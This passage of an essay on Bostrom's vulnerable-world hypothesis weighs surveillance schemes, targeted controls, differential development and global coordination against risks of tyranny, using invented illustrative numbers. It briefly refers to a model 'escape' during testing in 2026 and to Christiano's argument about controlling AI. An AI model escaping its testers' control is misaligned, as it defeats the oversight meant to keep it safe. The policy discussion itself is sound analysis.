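On present evidence, both readings are partly right. Companies and the European Union have adapted in ways that assuming fixed governance would miss. The weakest results are in cooperation between the great powers, where Bostrom also expects the slowest progress.

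### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The next useful evidence on hacking should come when people can freely download a model as capable as Mythos. That will test whether hospitals, water companies and local governments have installed most of the repairs. If the damage from attacks stays about level, the buffer worked. If criminals break into many places through flaws that Glasswing had found a year earlier, the software makers adapted in time but their customers did not.

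Researchers would have to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. Few successes could mean that defenses are strong, or that hardly anyone is trying, as with mail-order DNA. Good results would also be stronger evidence about hacking than about pathogens, because defenders against hacking can learn from thousands of small failures.

The European law should be judged by whether the Commission can make a company change how it tests its next model. A fine in 2028 for an escape in 2026 would be a weaker result. If courts decide that the Act does not cover such tests, legislators would have to amend it, and they took two years and eight months to agree on the original.

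Nobody can tell how much influence an evaluator such as METR has over a company such as Anthropic until the two disagree about whether a model is safe to release. The optimists would have strong evidence if a company held back a profitable model because of an evaluator's published warning. If a company instead ended an evaluator's access after a harsh report, that would strongly support the pessimists.

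Another international declaration by the same governments would be weak evidence that institutions are keeping up. It would be much stronger evidence if the United States and China let each other verify compliance with a limit that neither wants, such as a cap on training runs or a rule against deploying models that fail an agreed test.

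## Should governance be strengthened before a specific danger appears?

People who expect institutions to respond too late have a reason to build stronger policing and global governance now, without knowing what the danger will be, while those who expect a timely response can leave drastic measures until a particular danger appears. Bostrom argues for an early start, mainly because there may not be enough time to prepare once the danger is known. The measure he describes in most detail is a surveillance system, and his critics think it could be as dangerous as the threats it is meant to stop.

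### The High-tech Panopticon

In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" scheme, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of everything such a system could do. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, surroundings and activities. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

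The software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them, while other software and other people monitored the officers. Bostrom also suggests that the system could send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities would learn who was in it only if at least ten of the citizens thought it deserved investigation. In a smaller version, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. That would be far less intrusive, but it would miss an attacker who wasn't on the list.

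Bostrom uses the often-quoted figure of $140 per person per year as an example of a price low enough to make universal monitoring affordable, not as an estimate of what the system would cost. For today's population, it comes to about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at this price, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime that governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons. The calculation does not include a value for lost privacy.

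Bostrom offers all this as one consideration in favor of stronger policing and global governance, and makes no overall recommendation. He says "almost nothing" about the disadvantages, partly because they are well known, and warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are weak. An earlier version of *Democratising Risk* therefore overstates his position by calling the Panopticon his "preferred solution".

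### Keeping it on standby

Governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. If somebody then published an easy recipe for mass destruction, officials could turn on full monitoring within hours. But even a standby system would intrude on ordinary life, because people would already need to have their tags and officers would need practice monitoring real people to become reliable.

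Bostrom quotes a warning from Julian Sanchez, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute. In June 2013, just after the public learned that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Sanchez criticized two fellow libertarians' defense of the program in *A Reply to Epstein & Pilon on NSA's Metadata Program*. He imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant, a rule they obeyed for many years. He warned that the cameras would still be hard to get rid of, and "too potent a tool of control" if the people in charge misused them out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgment.

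Sanchez argued in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010) that the design of technology often limits surveillance as much as the law does. He cited a tool that made police requests for data so cheap and easy that the company running it expected millions of them. In *Statement of Julian Sanchez* (2013), his testimony to a Senate committee, he described how the government had collected Internet records in bulk under a power the public had understood to be limited. A legal promise to keep a system on standby could weaken in the same way.

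Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" to make abuse harder. Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they needed. He admits that people might subvert such a project, that flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and that other governments might copy the system without its safeguards.

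Requiring more approvals would also make the system less reliable in an emergency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five independent bodies must all agree, and that each would wrongly approve one abusive request in five. About one abusive request in 3,000 would get through. But if each body also wrongly refused, or could not be reached, in one real emergency out of 20, the system would fail to start in 23 percent of emergencies. Requiring three approvals out of five would cut that failure rate to about 0.1 percent, but almost 6 percent of abusive requests would succeed. These figures hold only if the bodies make their mistakes independently, which they would not do if one party controlled all five.

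### The case for waiting

If people wait, they may learn which kind of danger they face and be able to choose a response that fits it. A worldwide network of surveillance tags, for example, would do little about a race between states to build a new weapon. Cameras and computing are also getting cheaper, so a government that started later could probably build a surveillance system faster. And if institutions respond well when they need to, people will have avoided decades of risk from a system they never needed.

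The main reason for waiting is that governments abuse strong powers. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use an emergency to strengthen their own authority. They say that routine use of emergency powers helped bring down the Roman Republic and Germany's Weimar Republic. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since countries that grant such powers may differ in other ways.

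Most of these governments took or used their powers during a crisis, which is also a reason not to wait for one. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it prevented a reckless one that frightened officials would otherwise start later. This is probably his best answer to Sanchez, but it works only if the careful project does prevent the reckless one. A frightened government might instead take over the existing system and remove its safeguards.

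In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that a powerful state would want to protect humanity. He points out that states have caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to prevent every attack, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and suppress inventions that might enrich its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, so it might actively seek black balls.

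Tabarrok's argument is strongest against a single world state, whose subjects would have nowhere to flee, and weaker against separate national systems under a treaty, which Bostrom's proposal also allows. Some of the deaths Tabarrok counts came from conquest, which a world authority might prevent, and a state without foreign rivals would have less need for new weapons. But he is right that a government that can do something useful won't necessarily do it. Bostrom concedes part of this in his notes, where he imagines a ruler with robot workers and an AI police force who could kill much of the population without wrecking the economy or provoking a successful revolt.

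Surveillance could also increase the number of dangerous people it is meant to catch. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which monitoring drifts toward totalitarian rule, the repression radicalizes more people, and the government responds with more monitoring. This would enlarge what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, even as police became better at watching it.

### Who gets to decide?

Cremer and Kemp object that the people who recommend drastic protective measures are a small and unusual group. Some people would welcome Bostrom's proposal and others would be appalled by it, depending on how they weigh safety against liberty, and risk experts have no special authority to settle that. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such policies and a wider public to approve them. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that people are unlikely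 to accept an extreme risk they would bear themselves.

A citizens' assembly could sensibly decide whether to build a surveillance system, who should control it, and when it must shut down, but the assembly could not meet in the few hours after a dangerous recipe appeared online. Officials might also be unable to describe the danger without spreading the recipe. Voters who want control over emergency powers therefore have to set the rules beforehand, which is a reason to debate the system early even if they decide not to build it.

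One country's voters also cannot decide for everyone. If a single pathogen could kill billions, other states would have good reason to complain about a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. And if a dominant superpower imposed protection on everyone else, most of the people being protected would never have voted for it.

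### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball this century. If one appears, the chance of devastation is 40 percent in an unprepared world and 10 percent in a prepared one. Preparation therefore lowers the risk by 30 percentage points if a black ball appears, and by 3 points overall (10% × 30).

The system may also create a risk of lasting tyranny, and it does so whether or not a black ball ever appears. Building early is worthwhile if

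chance of a black ball × reduction in the chance of devastation > added chance of tyranny × badness of tyranny,

where the badness of devastation is 1. If people think lasting tyranny is equally bad, they should accept at most 3 points of added risk. If they think it is half as bad they can accept 6 points, and if twice as bad only 1.5. Some would call it worse, because civilization might recover from losing 15 percent of its people.

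Now suppose the prepared world still has a 10 percent chance of devastation, but people disagree about how well an unprepared world would adapt.

| Chance of devastation if unprepared | Chance if prepared | Overall risk that readiness prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8 points |
| 40% | 10% | 3 points |
| 20% | 10% | 1 point |
| 12% | 10% | 0.2 points |

Someone who thinks adaptation has a 90 percent chance of failing could accept an increase of up to 8 percentage points in the risk of tyranny, while someone who puts that chance at only 12 percent should accept almost none.

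A standby system would have to stay safe for a very long time. To keep the added risk of lasting tyranny below 3 percent over a century, the chance each year would have to be no more than about one in 3,300. No modern democracy has existed for even 330 years, so no democracy's record could show that a system was safe enough.

Waiting also carries a risk of tyranny. Suppose a system built early would have a 4 percent chance of ending in lasting tyranny, which on its own would outweigh the 3 points of benefit. But suppose frightened governments would otherwise rush to build a system whenever a black ball appeared, with a 20 percent chance of tyranny. The risk from waiting would then be 10% × 20% = 2 percent, so building early would add only 2 points of tyranny risk and would be the better choice. The comparison depends on guesses about how governments would behave under pressure, and nobody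 can make those guesses precisely.

Bostrom also expects monitoring to become more powerful without any deliberate plan. If he is right, deliberately building more of it adds less protection than it seems to, because much of the capacity will exist anyway. Independent oversight is less likely to develop without a plan, so it may be better to build that early instead.

### Targeted controls

A weaker measure can pass the same test if it adds almost no risk of tyranny. If it cut the chance of devastation by only 5 percentage points when a black ball appeared, it would lower the overall risk by half a point.

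Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin by tracking key materials, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, protecting whistleblowers, and making biotechnology suppliers verify their customers. A new technology may at first need special skills and equipment, so vetting a few thousand scientists could reduce the danger for several years while governments prepare for wider access. In 2019 he saw two weaknesses in the existing vetting of people who handle dangerous pathogens. Someone could look for a country with looser rules, and the rules covered samples of microbes more than the information and technology for making them.

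These controls work best against Type-1 dangers that depend on a scarce material, machine or skill. They would not stop Bostrom's easy bomb, which needs only common materials such as glass and batteries. Similar controls could help with some Type-2a weapons if states accepted inspectors, and with Type-2b damage if only a few companies made the harmful product. For Type-0 accidents, funders could ask for a second opinion on unusual experiments, though reviewers might miss the same flaw that the scientists missed.

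### Inventing the defense first

"Differential technological development" means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. People might avoid developing cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and work instead on air filters, outbreak monitoring or methods for finding secret weapons programs. This makes sense only if people have some clue about how dangerous a technology is before they invent it. Bostrom adapts his urn to include such clues by giving the balls different textures, which partly reveal their colors to someone reaching in.

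Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could judge such dangers years ahead, and they doubt that finely adjusting the speed of many connected technologies would be easier than banning the worst ones. This is a good objection to the part of the policy that slows technologies, which needs cooperation from nearly everyone who might do the work. The other part is easier because one government can pay for a vaccine factory without anyone else's permission.

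Tabarrok also prefers speeding up useful work. If regulators restrict a whole field, they may delay defenses along with weapons. Companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey a ban on laser enrichment, but North Korea might not, so the most dangerous users would be the ones to continue. A mistaken subsidy does less damage than a mistaken restriction, because most research has some benefit.

Markets supply too little protection, since most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Nielsen thinks the central problem is how to align a free society's markets and institutions with differential development. He raises the possibility of taxing AI companies for the harm their products cause, somewhat like a carbon tax. Taxing immediate harm would be easier than taxing a future catastrophe, and a company that caused one might not survive to pay.

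Differential development could help somewhat with all four types of vulnerability. Vaccines protect against a Type-1 pathogen, better detection of hidden weapons can make a Type-2a arms agreement safer to sign, and clean energy reduces the incentive to emit greenhouse gases that drives Type-2b warming. It helps least with Type-0, where nobody knows what to defend against. It also fails permanently if attack remains easier than defense even after people have invented everything useful.

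### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen has proposed, but not designed, a system of "provably beneficial surveillance" that would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He uses "provable" to mean backed by very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

He is hopeful partly because there should be plenty of room for improvement. Most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight and no real competition, and have seldom divided the work among people with different motives. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Apple has competitors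 and cannot imprison anybody, whereas a system that had to intercept attackers would need police. And even if software is proven to work as promised, a later government could replace it.

If it worked, this kind of surveillance would cover much the same dangers as the Panopticon. It would help mostly with Type-1 dangers, and sometimes with Type-2b dangers that involve activities that are hard to observe. It might help states verify an arms agreement, but it would not make them want one, and it would not reveal a Type-0 mistake that scientists had missed.

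### A map of dangerous technologies

Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance than prepare for whatever gets invented. His map would resemble the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show players which inventions lead to others. Researchers would use it to identify dangerous technologies, or "black balls," before anyone develops them, and steer away from them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to most drivers but not to a mechanic who knows roughly how the parts fit together.

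However, the mechanic has seen many cars before, whereas nobody has seen a complete set of possible technologies. Ćirković acknowledges the objection that the map may be too complex to draw, but replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. He gives the example of Orville Wright, who thought no airplane would fly from New York to Paris. But Wright's mistake also shows how hard it can be for an inventor to predict his own field.

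An accurate map could be dangerous too. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. A map that marked the worst inventions might help attackers in the same way, so researchers would have to keep parts of it secret.

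In principle the map could cover every type of vulnerability, including some Type-0 accidents if the people drawing it noticed what others had missed. But it would provide only a warning, and somebody would still have to act on it.

### Coordination, and the value of delay

In *Handling destructive technology*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) argues that learning to control advanced AI would only be "delaying the inevitable", because the world will need global coordination anyway. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is safer in one respect, but its owner might tell it to design a weapon, and people might later invent something just as destructive that has nothing to do with AI. Christiano still thinks work on controlling AI could do a great deal of good. Delay is useful if people spend the extra time learning to coordinate, perhaps with the AI's help.

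Nielsen (2025) agrees in *ASI existential risk* that obedient AI would still leave a large danger, because very powerful AI would make other destructive technologies easier to create. He is less positive about AI safety work because he thinks much of it speeds up progress toward AI that could do this.

Coordination is the natural remedy for Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities, which arise from the incentives of states or of many people. It could also help with Type-1 without universal surveillance, as long as the dangerous technology needs large factories or data centers that inspectors can find. Once the technology runs on a home computer, governments have to watch individuals instead.

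Governments could prepare to coordinate before they agree that they need to. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favors "building the brakes", or creating the option to slow or stop AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Like the Panopticon, this power would be held in reserve, but it could involve watching a limited number of large computing centers instead of everybody's home. Whoever controlled it could still hold back rivals, so the question of who should have that control would remain.

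| Measure | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b | Type-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Strong | Weak, and could make conflict worse | Useful where harm is hard to observe | None |
| Targeted controls | Useful where something essential is scarce | Useful if states accept inspectors | Useful if producers are few | Weak |
| Protective technology first | Strong if a defense exists | Some help | Strong if substitutes exist | Weak |
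| Provably beneficial surveillance | Strong if anyone can build it | Some help with verification | Useful where harm is hard to observe | None |
| Map of dangerous technologies | Warning only | Warning only | Warning only | Occasional warning |
| Global coordination | Useful if inspectors can find the equipment | Strong | Strong | Indirect |

Air filters and disease monitoring would be worth buying even if nobody ever invented a technology that could destroy civilization, because they also protect people from ordinary diseases. The hardest case for such limited measures is a weapon that anyone can make from common materials and that no known defense can stop. Bostrom is right that they could all fail against it. Anyone who thinks such a weapon is likely has a strong reason to prepare surveillance early, but people who think it very unlikely have more to fear from the surveillance.
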